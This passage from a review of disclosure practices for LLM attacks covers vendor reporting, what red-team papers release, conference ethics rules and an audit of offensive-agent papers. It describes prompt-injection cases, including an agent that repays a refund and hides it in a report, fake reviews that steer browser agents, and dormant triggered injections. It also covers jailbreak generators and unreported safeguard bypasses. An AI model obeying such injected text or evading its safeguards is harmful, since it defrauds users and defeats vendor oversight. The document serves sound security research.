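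Five months is longer than the usual 90 days, but some users were still exposed on publication day. Because some vendors had refused to fix the flaw, no publication date could have avoided this. Waiting also carries a risk, because vendors that release a fix early can reveal the flaw. OpenAI's fix, which adds random filler to each piece of the answer, was visible by mid-September in a public update to the company's programming library, and an attentive reader could have asked what the filler was for.

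The network company Cloudflare had already added such filler in March 2024, after other researchers published a related attack. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted something similar only after McDonald and Bar Or reported to them, so in this case private reports did more to get the defence adopted than publishing the attack and a working defence had. The filler is only a partial defence. On one Microsoft-hosted model it lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, which the researchers judged enough to remove the practical risk for now.

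Both researchers worked at Microsoft, whose security response centre helped them notify the other vendors. Most people who find an attack have no such office to help them.

### Researchers on their own

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how a university researcher reported a jailbreak to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Rivasseau wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, and got no meaningful answer. Finding no other way to report a jailbreak, he emailed researchers whose addresses appeared on Anthropic's papers. One replied, accepted a detailed report and promised to pass it on.

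OpenAI received his report through a web form on 20 May and responded within days. He sent a full transcript, and the support staff said they had forwarded his findings to the responsible teams. He used the report function inside Gemini twice on the same day and heard nothing from Google.

The record covers one researcher reporting one attack, and he used a different kind of channel each time. For example, using a report button inside a chatbot shows little about how Google's security staff would have responded. Still, Piao and colleagues single out Anthropic as one of nine companies that actively encourage AI reports, and it runs a jailbreak bounty. But people must apply to join the bounty, so it doesn't help much when someone outside it has already found something.

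Rivasseau can't confirm that his reports had any effect. In June, Anthropic released a model without a setting his attack relied on. He had recommended removing it and would "like to believe" that he influenced the decision. If he had reported an ordinary software flaw, he might have had an advisory or a CVE number as evidence, as Meged did. He is keeping his code private until the developers have mitigations in place, and if they don't announce them, he will have to test for them himself.

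*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) describes an attack that made five safety guards, which are models that check text before an application acts on it, approve harmful text. Kanwat told all five vendors in October 2026, finished the paper that same month, and had received no replies. A few weeks of silence is weak evidence of how vendors respond, since even the repair Anthropic made within four days, mentioned earlier, concerned a single product with an obvious fault.

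Kanwat set no embargo because he had already described the attack informally on his blog in September. He had not yet contacted any vendors, so the public learned of the attack before they did. He did offer vendors a training method that cut the attack's success on one guard from 75% to around 1% for the attack families he tested, but a program that searched for ways around the retrained guard still succeeded on 47 of 50 items. Several of these guards are free to download and run, so a vendor that adopts the method can release a better version but can't replace the copies people already have.

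### Telling nobody

Some researchers don't report their attacks to vendors. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes prompt injections suited to a particular job and spreads their effect over several steps. They kept 479 injections that worked, 240 against Claude Code and 239 against Codex. In one, an agent is processing refunds for a shop when a tool returns a false message that an earlier refund never arrived. Three steps later the agent pays the $3,612.59 refund again, then lists the payment in an otherwise normal report. All the attacks took place in simulated settings with invented or openly licensed data.

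The researchers told neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. They reasoned that indirect prompt injection is a known class of attack, that the agents used only permissions the task had given them, and that the attack bypassed no product safety mechanism. They attribute the exposure to how people use agents rather than to one vendor's code.

This is a good argument against an embargo, because the vendor has no particular fault to repair by a deadline, and other researchers and criminals already know that injections exist. It is a much weaker argument against emailing the vendor. Meged's attacks also relied on prompt injection, and they led to repairs at three companies because each product also had an underlying flaw. Researchers outside a company can't always rule out such a flaw, and asking the company is an easy way to find out.

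Liu and colleagues also designed a defence the vendors could use, a checker that examines each consequential action just before the agent takes it. When Claude Sonnet 5 did the checking, it caught 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and wrongly blocked 6–8% of the others. Anthropic and OpenAI might find that error rate too high, but a security team would want 479 working examples and a candidate defence early. The researchers released the benchmark, prompts and code publicly, so anyone, including the vendors, can find them. AI Now was in nearly the same situation in July and told both vendors anyway.

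### What companies reveal about their own agents

Vendors also have to decide what to disclose when their own agents cause trouble. Manifold Security, an AI security company, has collected 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

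These figures come from Manifold, a vendor that benefits if customers find agents alarming. The 70 days can't be compared directly with a 90-day embargo, because they start at the agent's first action, which the company may not have noticed until much later. The count also leaves out undisclosed incidents. The effect of the missing details is clearer, because a customer who doesn't know which model misbehaved can't tell whether she is running it.

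Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that CVE records are a decent but imperfect model for what a disclosure should contain. He would also warn the software's users before telling the public. Anthropic's advisory on the Hugging Face flaw listed the affected and fixed versions of Claude Code. Disclosures of incidents involving a model's behaviour seldom include that much detail, even though vendors turn away outside researchers whose results they can't reproduce.

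## Which parts of an attack do researchers release, and which do they hold back?

Liu and colleagues have publicly released their prompts and code, while Rivasseau is keeping his code private for now. Five other papers fall between these two. All publish the finding and the success rates, but they differ in what else they release.

Two of the papers study jailbreaks. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had one model spend up to ten rounds trying to persuade three leading models to break their rules. In *RedCodeAgent*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) built an LLM agent that attacks coding agents automatically. Players of an online game supplied the attacks for b3, the benchmark in *Breaking Agent Backbones* by Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025). Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) misled agents with fake customer reviews in *Voluntary Servitude*. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak,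 Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied injections that do nothing until a later event triggers them, and built a detector called DeFuse.

| Paper | Released | Held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owiredu-Ashley | Code, logs, scores and the model that writes the attacks | The exact attack prompts, and two of the five harmful goals; researchers can ask for them | Exact wording would help attackers more than research |
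| Guo and colleagues | Code and data | The full set of successful prompts and the agent's memory of past attacks | These parts could help misuse most directly |
| Bazinska and colleagues | Test scenarios, code and a weaker set of attacks | The most effective attacks | Limits misuse, and stops developers from tuning models to the test |
| Zendel and colleagues | The defence in full and one sample from each family of attack | Templates and payloads, until an embargo ends; after that, people can request them | The attack is a vulnerability in deployed products, but defenders shouldn't have to wait |
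| Szczepaniak and colleagues | Overall success rates and a description of the method | Dataset, attack generator and product-specific details, until vendors can act; after that, vetted researchers can request the generator | Several targets are commercial products |

The rows are ordered by how much each team withheld, from least to most. An attacker might rank them differently, because some withheld material is easy to recreate from what the researchers released.

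### Withholding the prompts and releasing what wrote them

Ordinary models make poor attackers because they often refuse to write attacks. In Owiredu-Ashley's early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests. He therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on about 10,700 adversarial examples. The resulting attacker broke the target's safeguards in 4 of 15 conversations, three times with its first message.

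He names the broad kinds of framing that worked, which earlier papers had already described, but keeps the prompts private. He writes that printing the exact wording could help attackers "without commensurate research benefit". However, he lists the trained attacker, which can write more prompts, among the things his project releases. Running it costs some money, since he used four high-end data-centre chips, but it takes much less skill than building it did.

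A researcher whose logs store each prompt next to the target model's reply has to remove the prompts before release. Even then, a reply can reveal what the prompt asked for, because a model that agrees to a request often restates it.

Guo and colleagues built an agent that raises the same difficulty. Its user supplies a harmful goal, such as getting a coding agent to delete a protected file. The attacking agent searches its memory for similar attacks that worked, chooses from a set of known jailbreak methods, and sends the result to the target. A program then checks in a sandbox whether the harmful action happened. If it did, the attacking agent saves the attempt to memory, including which methods it used, why it chose them and how long they took. On one open-source coding agent, this approach succeeded in 82 of 810 test cases where every older method in the comparison had failed.

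The memory is a record of what works, and anyone who has the working agent can probably rebuild much of this restricted material by running it. Guo and colleagues found that the agent needed a memory but performed about as well when it started with an empty one, because it filled the memory as it ran. Of its successes, 91% took four steps or fewer. The restriction mainly stops people who would copy a finished prompt but wouldn't set up the software.

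### A public dataset without the best attacks

Bazinska and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Lakera, wanted to compare the models that developers build agents around. They invented ten applications, including a travel planner and a legal assistant, and froze each one at the moment the attacker's text reaches the model. Each of these "threat snapshots" contains everything the model would receive at that moment, the place where the attack goes, and a rule for scoring the model's output from 0 to 1. They made three versions of each application with different defences, for a total of 30 snapshots.

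They then recruited 947 people to attack the applications in a game called Gandalf Agent Breaker. The game randomly assigned each player one of seven models and scored every attempt out of 100. Players needed more than 75 to reach the next level, and a leaderboard encouraged them to keep improving their attacks. The researchers calculated the scores with fixed formulas rather than another model, because players might have attacked that model instead of the applications.

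The players wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. Bazinska and colleagues ranked the successful ones by sending each to all seven models repeatedly and averaging its scores. They kept the top seven for each snapshot, 210 in total, or about one in every thousand attacks collected. These 210 are optimised attack prompts that people, rather than a program, refined.

The researchers used the 210 to test 34 models. Each model faced 21 attacks in each of the 30 snapshots, five times over, and its vulnerability score is the average of all those results. They left the most effective attacks out of the public dataset, which has "weak" in its name. The average public attack scores 0.18 across the models, while the 210 average 0.56. (The players who wrote the 210 presumably still know them, even if they don't know that their attacks made the list.)

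Keeping the best attacks private also protects the benchmark. A developer who had the 210 attacks could train a model to resist those specific strings, and the model would then score well without being much safer. Machine-learning researchers often keep test questions secret for this reason, so Bazinska and colleagues would have had reason to withhold the attacks even if nobody could misuse them.

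The public version still includes the scenarios and the scoring code. With these, an engineer can test a new model, compare two models under the same conditions, or check how many attacks a filter stops when added to an old model. She can't tell how well any of these models would resist a determined attacker, because a low score might mean that the model is strong or just that the attacks are weak.

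Comparisons between models seem to remain fairly reliable when the attacks are weakened. In one test, the researchers removed every attack that had scored above 0.75 on any model, chose a new set from the rest and ranked the models again. The ranking stayed mostly the same, although attack quality affected it more than other changes to how they chose the set. In another, they had a model rewrite the attacks for new scenarios and then back for the original ones, which made them less effective. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.57 with the original, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. They estimated that about one random ranking in ten would have matched at least as well. Results on weak attacks are therefore informative when the gap between two models is large, but a small gap may mean nothing.

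Ranking attacks by their average score can also make a dangerous attack look safe to release. An attack that always worked on one of the seven models and never on the other six would average only 0.14. It would look weaker than a typical public attack, yet it would be ideal for someone whose target runs on that one model. The filter from the first check would catch this attack because it drops any that did well on even one model.

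Before releasing the data, Bazinska and colleagues were contacting all the affected model providers to give them a chance to patch their models. A provider could use the time to train against the attacks or improve its filters, but the underlying weakness would remain, as it did with Bargury's blocked prompts. If providers received the 210 best attacks and trained on them, they would also spoil the test.

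The researchers also withheld the full instructions they gave to the model that rewrote attacks for new scenarios. They printed only an excerpt because the full text would work as a small attack generator.

### Voluntary Servitude: defence first, payloads later

Zendel and colleagues added fake reviews to customer review pages that an AI assistant might read when a traveller asks it to recommend a guide for a historical tour. The fake reviews reported serious safety problems at established businesses and recommended a competitor that the researchers had invented. Although nothing in the reviews was addressed to the assistant, it ruled out the honest businesses by its own reasoning, based on the warnings, and recommended the fake one.

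Fake safety warnings are still prompt injection, but they contain no command for a filter to recognise. In tests with four models and ten kinds of travel service, they succeeded in 60.4% of cases, compared with 66.0% for ordinary injections, which order the model to do something. The researchers then added Lakera's commercial detector, which let through 78% of the fake warnings but only 16% of the ordinary injections. Multiplying each success rate by the share that gets past the detector gives 47.1% for the warnings and 10.6% for the ordinary injections.

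The attack also worked on real browser agents reading a page the researchers hosted. Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the invented company in all 20 trials, and Perplexity's Comet chose it in 12 of 20.

Zendel and colleagues treated their finding as a vulnerability. Before releasing any materials, they notified the providers of every model they tested and the makers of four browser agents and two detectors. Each notice included their defence and started a 90-day embargo, which they extend if the vendor is working on a fix.

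The paper prints the defence word for word, along with the instructions for the model that judged the results. It also includes a shortened sample from each of three families of fake review: safety warnings, official endorsements and favourable comparisons. The complete templates, the payloads and the collected review pages stay private until the embargo ends. After that, people will have to request them and accept research-use terms. The test harness is already available on request.

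This embargo ends with gated access, whereas an embargo on a software flaw usually ends with publication. Gated access makes sense for a weakness that vendors can reduce but not remove, because agents without the defence will still be exposed when the 90 days end, including those from companies that nobody notified.

One of the researchers, Stav Cohen, leads an AI security research team at Bargury's company, Zenity, even though Bargury opposes private reports for most injections. Zenity didn't fund or direct the study. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Zendel and colleagues gave vendors a defence against a whole family of attacks rather than a single prompt to block, and they told the public about the problem without waiting for every vendor to use that defence.

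### How well the defence works

The defence is a short addition to the agent's standing instructions. It tells the agent to treat a safety complaint as unverified if only a small minority of sources mention it, or if the accounts making it are suspiciously alike in wording, timing or structure. The agent may still mention the complaint, but needs independent confirmation before rejecting a business on safety grounds.

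Zendel and colleagues tested this instruction on three models with 150 questions each. Attack success fell from 68.4% to 3.6% overall, to about 1% on Grok 4.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and to 8.7% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The agents still mentioned the planted warning in 98.4% of their answers, but the share in which they rejected an honest business because of it fell from 90.9% to 4.0%. The instruction therefore seems to work as its designers intended, by changing what the agent does with a warning it has read.

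The 3.6% figure applies to a non-adaptive attacker, who writes the same reviews whether or not the defence is in place. A real attacker can now read the defence and try to fake the independent confirmation it requires. The researchers point this out but did not test it.

Their test may also have favoured the defence, which instructs the agent to distrust complaints that share a common structure. They wrote the fake reviews from templates, with help from LLMs, so the reviews have such a structure. An attacker who wrote each review from scratch might do better, even without having read the defence.

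### What the samples already reveal

The three printed samples show the tone and content of a successful fake review, and each comes with the answer it produced. The body of the paper describes the parts of a payload and explains which kinds of claim influence the models. For example, a fake safety warning succeeded in 60.4% of cases, but an accusation of unethical conduct in the same position succeeded in only 8.2%. The paper also shows that an attacker needs only a few fake reviews. On a page of 120 reviews, four fake ones succeeded 74% of the time and 32 succeeded 78% of the time.

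A competent writer or an LLM could probably produce a usable attack from this information. The withheld payloads would save an attacker some work, but he would still have to rewrite them to promote his own business. They are also less refined than the 210 attacks in b3, because the researchers neither tuned them against the detectors nor selected them from hundreds of thousands of attempts. Withholding them therefore denies an attacker less than withholding an optimised attack prompt would.

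Readers can still use the samples to check that the reviews contain no hidden commands, and security teams can use them to test whether their own filters would catch this kind of text. Zendel and colleagues could have described the three families without printing any examples, but their main claim, that ordinary-looking reviews can control an agent, would have been harder to believe.

### Testing the defence without the payloads

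Outsiders can test the defence by writing their own fake reviews. They need an invented business, a page of harmless reviews to mix the fake ones into, and a list of questions a customer might ask. They run the agent on the same pages with and without the published instruction and count how often it recommends the invented business. They can score the answers with the published judging instructions, although they should check some by hand. A person who relabelled 100 answers agreed with the judge 90% of the time on whether the attack had succeeded, but agreed much less on how the agent had reached its choice.

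She has to compare her own success rates with and without the defence, because a low rate with it on means little if her attacks were weak to begin with. Without the defence, the safety warnings misled Claude Haiku 4.5 in 22.5% of cases across all ten kinds of travel service, but in 52.7% across the three that Zendel and colleagues chose for the defence test. If her figure differs from theirs, she can't tell whether the cause is her reviews, her pages or a change in the model. She can test whether the defence works against her attacks, but she can't confirm the reported drop from 68.4% to 3.6%.

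In some ways, a company would learn more from her test than from an exact repeat. Reviews written by a different author would show whether the defence depends on the style of the original templates. She could also try an adaptive attack, which the original study left out.

The defence instructs the agent not to reject a business over a reported danger until someone else confirms it, but sometimes a single customer is the first to report a real danger. Zendel and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but didn't measure it. An outsider could measure it without an attack, by giving the agent pages that contain one genuine warning and counting how often it still recommends the dangerous business. This is the most useful missing test, and a company should want the result before it adopts the defence.

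### When the defence is made from the attack

Zendel and colleagues could publish their defence immediately because it contains no attack. Deciding what to publish was harder for Szczepaniak and colleagues, at Tel Aviv University, who studied injections that stay dormant when the agent first reads them and act only when a condition is met, such as the user ending the conversation politely. In tests on seven models, these injections succeeded in 16.5% of attempts on average, compared with 2.4% for the same goals written as immediate commands.

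Existing detectors performed poorly on dormant injections because nobody had trained them on any. To supply examples, the researchers built a generator that assembles attacks from lists of interchangeable parts and can produce about 800,000 combinations. In their test, 34.3% of attacks succeeded with no detector in place. Two existing detectors retrained on this kind of data reduced that to about 8%. The researchers' own detector, DeFuse, reduced it to 3.0% when they set it to flag about 5% of harmless documents. That setting suits short texts, but on full-length government reports a similar setting flagged 84% of harmless documents. The researchers didn't test DeFuse against an attacker who rephrases the condition to evade it.

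The generator that produces training examples for defenders also writes attacks, so Szczepaniak and colleagues are withholding it and the dataset until they have notified every affected vendor and given each a standard period to make repairs. Vetted researchers will then be able to request the generator and the detector. Until then, a company that wants to protect its own agent has to produce its own training examples.

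The researchers posted the paper before they had finished notifying vendors, so some vendors may have learned of the problem from the paper. It names nine commercial agents and reports that the attack succeeded in 43–83% of trials, with 30 trials per agent. An attacker who reads it learns which products are worth trying, but not the exact text that worked on them.

The paper also reveals part of what the researchers are withholding. It includes two complete examples of dormant injections, several entries from each of the generator's lists, and an explanation of how the generator combines them. Szczepaniak and colleagues say none of this is a working payload against a named product, and they describe the generator's output as templates for training detectors, not finished exploits. But a programmer could use the description to build a rough copy of the generator, though it would have fewer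 patterns and nobody knows how well its attacks would work.

Some researchers release attack templates with the harmful content removed, which keeps dangerous instructions out of the dataset. But if the remaining wording is what gets past the model, an attacker can insert their own goal, which is usually the easiest part to write. Removing the content protects more when the content itself is dangerous, as when a question about making a weapon includes part of the answer.

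### Who gets access

Gated access requires someone to decide who qualifies. Owiredu-Ashley offers summaries of his two withheld goals to "verified AI safety researchers", and Szczepaniak and colleagues promise access to "vetted researchers". Neither ethics statement includes a procedure for checking applicants. A university address is easy to verify, but requiring one would exclude independent researchers, including Owiredu-Ashley.

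Access may also depend on one person. Requests for the *Voluntary Servitude* materials go to the personal email address of Ilan Zendel, who was an undergraduate during the project. If he stops answering in a few years, the payloads may become unavailable even to people with good reasons to see them. Once he has sent someone a copy, he has to trust them to follow the research-use terms. He can refuse further requests from a person who breaks them, but he can't take the file back.

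### Proving that a withheld file hasn't changed

A reader who obtains withheld payloads a year after publication can't be sure they are the ones the researcher tested. The researcher might have replaced some that didn't work, or corrected an embarrassing mistake in the logs. To guard against such changes, *Unvalidated Trust* proposes an archive with an open and a restricted tier, plus a cryptographic commitment. The researcher publishes a hash of the restricted material, which lets readers check later that it hasn't changed, without making it public now.

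Security teams share the same kind of fingerprint, called a hash, for computer viruses. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. That sensitivity makes a hash a poor warning about an injection, but it is what the reader wants here. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

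Marta's researcher could use a commitment as follows. She puts her successful prompts, transcripts and scores into a single file, *m*. She then generates a long random string, *r*, places it in front of the file and calculates

*c* = SHA-256(*r* followed by *m*).

The researcher prints the hash *c* in her paper and keeps *r* and *m* private. A year later, she gives both to an approved reader, who recomputes the hash. If the result matches the printed *c*, the file is the one she had when the paper came out. She should print *c* somewhere she can't quietly edit, since a hash on her own website would prove little.

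The random string prevents guessing. Suppose the researcher had hashed only her best attack paragraph, and her paper printed that paragraph with three words blanked out. An attacker could fill in likely words and hash each version until one matched. With the random string in front, he would also have to guess the string, which is hopeless if it is long enough.

A researcher who may later want to reveal one prompt and keep the others private can hash each prompt with its own random string, put the hashes in a list and publish only the hash of the list. To reveal the seventeenth prompt, she hands over that prompt, its random string and the list. The reader can then check that the prompt and string hash to the seventeenth entry, and that the list hashes to the published value, without learning anything useful about the other prompts.

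A matching hash shows only that the researcher handed over the same prompts she hashed, not that the attack works. The hash would still match if she had filled the file with useless paragraphs and made up her 60% success rate, or if she had left out all her failed runs. To find out whether the attack works, someone has to run it on the same model with the same settings, and the vendor may have updated or retired that model by then. If the attack fails a year later, the vendor may have fixed the weakness, or the original result may have been wrong.

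## What do security conferences require, and do papers meet it?

Academic researchers have less freedom than Bargury or Rehberger to decide what to release, because they usually need a conference to accept their papers. Each conference sets out its rules in a yearly call for papers. Security conferences tightened theirs after researchers experimented on the Linux kernel without its developers' consent. Several set up committees to check the ethics of submissions. For 2026, six well-known conferences reserve the right to reject a paper that handles ethics badly.

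### The Menlo Report

Four of the six conferences refer authors, directly or through another conference's rules, to *The Menlo Report*, an ethical framework for research on information and communication technology. The US Department of Homeland Security published it in 2012. It adapts the three principles of the 1979 Belmont Report (respect for persons, beneficence and justice), which was written for medical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest.

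Respect for persons means that people should have a say in research that affects them, so Marta's researcher couldn't try her paragraph on a real guesthouse without asking the owner. Beneficence means seeking the most benefit for the least harm, both in the experiment and in what she publishes. Justice concerns who gets the benefits and who carries the risks, so it would count against her if a published attack exposed small businesses while only large companies could afford the defence. Respect for law and public interest requires her to obey the law and be open about what she did.

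These principles can point in different directions, since being open about a method may mean printing something harmful.

### The rules for 2026

USENIX Security has the most detailed rules. Every paper needs an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations", and the chairs may reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing, inadequate or wrongly named. Authors normally fill it with a stakeholder analysis. They list everyone the research or its publication might affect, name the ethical principles they considered, and describe the possible harms. They explain what they did to reduce each harm and which harms remain. They justify the decision to do the research separately from the decision to publish it. If their principles conflict, they have to say which they followed and why.

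One lab wrote *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) to help with the first step, using worked examples from its own papers. Marta's researcher would list the assistant's users, the people whose mail those users hold, the assistant's maker, the company that trained the model, other companies using that model, and her own team. She should also list attackers, because publication changes what they can do. A leaked invoice that costs someone money is a tangible harm, while reading private mail violates a right even if nobody loses anything. Her remedy protects only one product's customers, so she would list the danger to other companies' customers in the appendix as an unmitigated harm.

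USENIX also says that approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that checks a university's research on people, isn't enough, because such boards may know little about security. Authors can't defend a procedure just by citing earlier papers that used it. Anyone who tests a live service has to consider the cost to its provider and the risk to its other users, so the researcher would have to justify sending it several thousand variants of her paragraph. USENIX adds that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to publish.

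The conferences differ most on when authors must tell a vendor about a flaw. USENIX expects authors to do so as soon as they find the flaw, since attackers may find it too. It may reject a paper if they haven't told the vendor by submission and can't show that waiting was better for users. IEEE S&P 2026 also recommends immediate disclosure but gives authors until the rebuttal, when they answer reviewers' questions.

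That later deadline can leave too little time for a 90-day embargo. In S&P's second round for 2026, rebuttals were due on 17 February and final papers on 17 April, and S&P publishes final papers immediately. An author who told the vendor on 17 February, the last permitted day, would have given it 59 days. USENIX can allow more time. An author who submitted in August 2025 and told the vendor that day could ask USENIX to hold an accepted paper back until the conference opened on 12 August 2026, almost a year later. But both conferences let authors post a preprint during review, so the attack may become public well before either date.

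ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* requires an ethics appendix only for papers that raise ethical concerns, including any that analyze real-world vulnerabilities, and refers authors to USENIX's policy for details. NDSS makes an ethics section optional but may reject a paper, whatever its scientific merit, if its authors haven't addressed the possible consequences of publishing. IEEE Euro S&P's *Call for Papers* has a short paragraph to the same effect. ACM ASIACCS asks authors, in its *Call for Papers*, to clarify any ethical or legal concerns about their results, including critical vulnerabilities and exploits. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, object that rules of a sentence or two leave authors unsure what to write.

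| Conference | Ethics section | Telling vendors about a flaw | Sharing code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Before submission, unless the authors justify a delay | Required at submission, with reasons for anything missing |
| IEEE S&P | Required, but it may consist of the word "None" | By the rebuttal deadline, with rare exceptions | Strongly encouraged |
| ACM CCS | Required if the work raises concerns | As at USENIX | Required within three days of submission, with reasons for anything missing |
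| NDSS | Optional | Authors of high-impact findings should at least have a plan | Strongly encouraged after acceptance |
| IEEE Euro S&P | None, but authors must discuss harms in the paper | No specific rule | Expected by default after acceptance |
| ACM ASIACCS | None, but authors should clarify concerns | No specific rule | Expected if the paper's claims rely on it |

### When sharing the attack would be dangerous

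The artefact-sharing policies in the last column can conflict with the policies in the other columns. Conferences want authors to share their artefacts (the code, data and other material behind a result) so that others can check the work. For a study of attacks, those artefacts may include the payloads and the attack generator.

Under USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, failing to share artefacts leads to immediate rejection, even for a paper that reviewers have conditionally accepted. But the 2026 call allows exceptions. In a second compulsory appendix, called "Open Science", authors must list every artefact needed to evaluate the paper and explain why any are missing. One acceptable reason is to stop people from misusing an attack method "before defenses are deployed". Both appendices must appear in the published paper, so readers can see the explanation.

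That exception suits a fixable flaw better than a lasting weakness, because a researcher can't say when an adequate defence against the weakness will exist. CCS's similar exception, for attack methods released "prematurely", has the same problem. Euro S&P lists malware samples, but not attack prompts, among its examples of material that authors can't always share. S&P and NDSS only encourage sharing, so a researcher could withhold her attack prompts there.

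CCS gives the most practical advice, which is to offer reviewers "partial, synthetic, or redacted artifacts". Marta's researcher could give them the fake mailbox, the scoring code and her weak first paragraph, and withhold the optimised one. Bazinska and colleagues did much the same when they released b3 with weaker attacks. Marta's researcher would still take a risk, because CCS's reviewers may decide they can't evaluate a claim without the missing material.

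A researcher might prefer to show the optimised prompts only to reviewers. USENIX seems to prevent this, since it accepts a paper only if every artefact the authors provided at submission stays publicly available. CCS appears to allow it, since its reviewers must keep artefacts confidential and it encourages but does not require authors to move them to a permanent public archive after acceptance. NDSS evaluates artefacts after acceptance, and secartifacts' *Call for Artifacts* requires authors to flag anything malicious or destructive by design so that evaluators can take precautions before running it.

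### Papers that go elsewhere

These rules only partly cover many attacks on LLMs because security conferences restrict which machine-learning papers they accept. USENIX may reject a machine-learning paper with little relevance to systems security, NDSS screens out papers that mainly contribute to AI, and ASIACCS discourages them. Researchers can instead submit such papers to a machine-learning conference or only post them as preprints.

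NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has had authors write statements about the broader impact of their work. These statements cover consequences for society in general, whereas USENIX sets specific duties such as telling the vendor. Happe and Cito conclude from an earlier audit of the NeurIPS statements that an ethics norm doesn't by itself get authors to deal with harm.

### An audit of 54 offensive agents

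Happe and Cito, of TU Wien, checked whether security papers do any better. They included a paper only if its main contribution was an offensive agent that its authors had run. They excluded benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, programs that only write exploits, and agents that only solve puzzle-style hacking contests.

In June 2026 they searched Scopus, a database that mostly covers peer-reviewed work, and 35 of the 215 results qualified. Because many papers in this field appear only as preprints, they also took the two earliest and most cited papers from that search and looked at later work that cited them. This gave 186 candidates, of which 19 more qualified, for a total of 54 papers.

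Happe and Cito assessed each paper on eleven dimensions. Ten come from both the Menlo Report and the conferences' 2026 rules. They added the eleventh, about future models, because an offensive agent can become more dangerous whenever someone switches it to a better model. For most dimensions, they recorded whether a paper covered the point explicitly, partly or not at all, and four dimensions also had a "not applicable" option. Happe scored all the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two LLMs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored the papers using the same instructions, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement.

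| What they looked for | What the 54 papers reported |
|---|---|
| A discussion of ethics | 37% had a separate section and 31% had scattered remarks |
| Stakeholders and their benefits | 56% named at least two stakeholders and 44% named one |
| Good and bad consequences | 44% mentioned both, including 7% that weighed them and explained the decision to go ahead |
| Dual use | 57% recognised it, including 35% that gave a concrete example |
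| The effect of better models | 17% mentioned it, including 4% that expected more harm |
| Protection of the experiment | 91% described at least one safeguard |
| Review by an ethics board | None of the 9 papers that might have needed one reported a review; a tenth reported an ethical screening |
| New flaws reported to vendors | Only one paper found any, and its authors reported them |
| Safeguard bypasses reported to the model's provider | None of the 9 papers (17%) that used a bypass |
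| Terms of release | 39% published code, 11% printed offensive prompts without the full code, 7% withheld or gated it for security reasons, and 43% said nothing |
| Advice for defenders | 31% gave some, including 7% with advice specific to LLM attackers |

The most common benefit cited, in 72% of papers, was relieving the shortage of penetration testers (people companies pay to break into their systems) or "democratizing" security. Tools that let less skilled people test a company's defences also help less skilled attackers, but only 31% of the papers listed attackers among the parties their work would affect.

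Happe and Cito's main finding is that papers that recognise dual use rarely act on it. They counted a countermeasure as concrete if researchers reported a flaw or bypass, restricted access to their material, or gave advice specific to LLM attackers. Eight papers (15%) qualified, compared with 57% that recognised dual use. Half of the eight qualified because they withheld or gated their code, so the 15% includes little that a defender could use. Also counting generic advice, such as tips on securing a server, raises the share to 33%.

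Authors took more care to contain their own experiments. For instance, they ran agents inside sandboxes or had a person approve each command. These safeguards stop an agent from accidentally accessing someone else's server during the experiment, but they don't protect anyone once another person downloads the code and removes them.

Happe and Cito also made the most charitable count they could. They treated every unreleased prototype as a deliberate precaution, included generic advice, and assumed that anyone who had protected the laboratory understood the wider danger. On those assumptions, 52 papers counted as recognising the risk and 38 as doing something about it, a smaller gap than in their stricter count.

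### Did papers that withheld material help defenders less?

Half of the papers released code or printed offensive prompts. If generic advice counts as a countermeasure, 41% of these papers offered one, compared with 26% of the rest. This difference does not support the conclusion that researchers who keep an attack secret also neglect to help defenders.

Each group contains 27 papers, so the difference is between 11 papers and 7, which could easily be chance. Being in the "withheld" group also doesn't reliably indicate deliberate secrecy, because only four of its papers gave security as the reason for restricting access and the other 23 didn't mention release at all. Some of those researchers may have had no plans for their code or never thought about releasing it.

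The four papers also count as having a countermeasure only because they restricted access. Without them, only three of the 23 papers that don't mention release offered defenders anything, and their advice was generic. This is probably because authors who don't discuss release also tend to say little about misuse. Of the papers that released something, 70% recognised dual use, compared with 44% of the rest. Researchers who deliberately withhold their payloads can still publish a detailed defence, as Zendel and colleagues did.

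### Bypasses that nobody reported

Nine papers bypassed a model's safeguards because the model would otherwise have refused to help with hacking. Three more chose a model with weaker safeguards. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see a bypass as a byproduct of building the agent rather than a finding worth reporting. The practice goes back to the two early papers from which they started their second search, one of which is their own.

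In three other papers, the researchers contacted model providers about dangerous abilities they had seen in tests. But a researcher who wanted to report a bypass might not have known where to send it, because few of the vendors in Piao and colleagues' study accepted jailbreak reports.

USENIX and S&P require authors to disclose vulnerabilities, but neither specifies whether a safeguard bypass counts as one. S&P's definition covers "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", which is probably broad enough to include a bypass. At USENIX, an author could no longer excuse a bypass by saying that everyone in the field does it.

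### How far the audit answers the question

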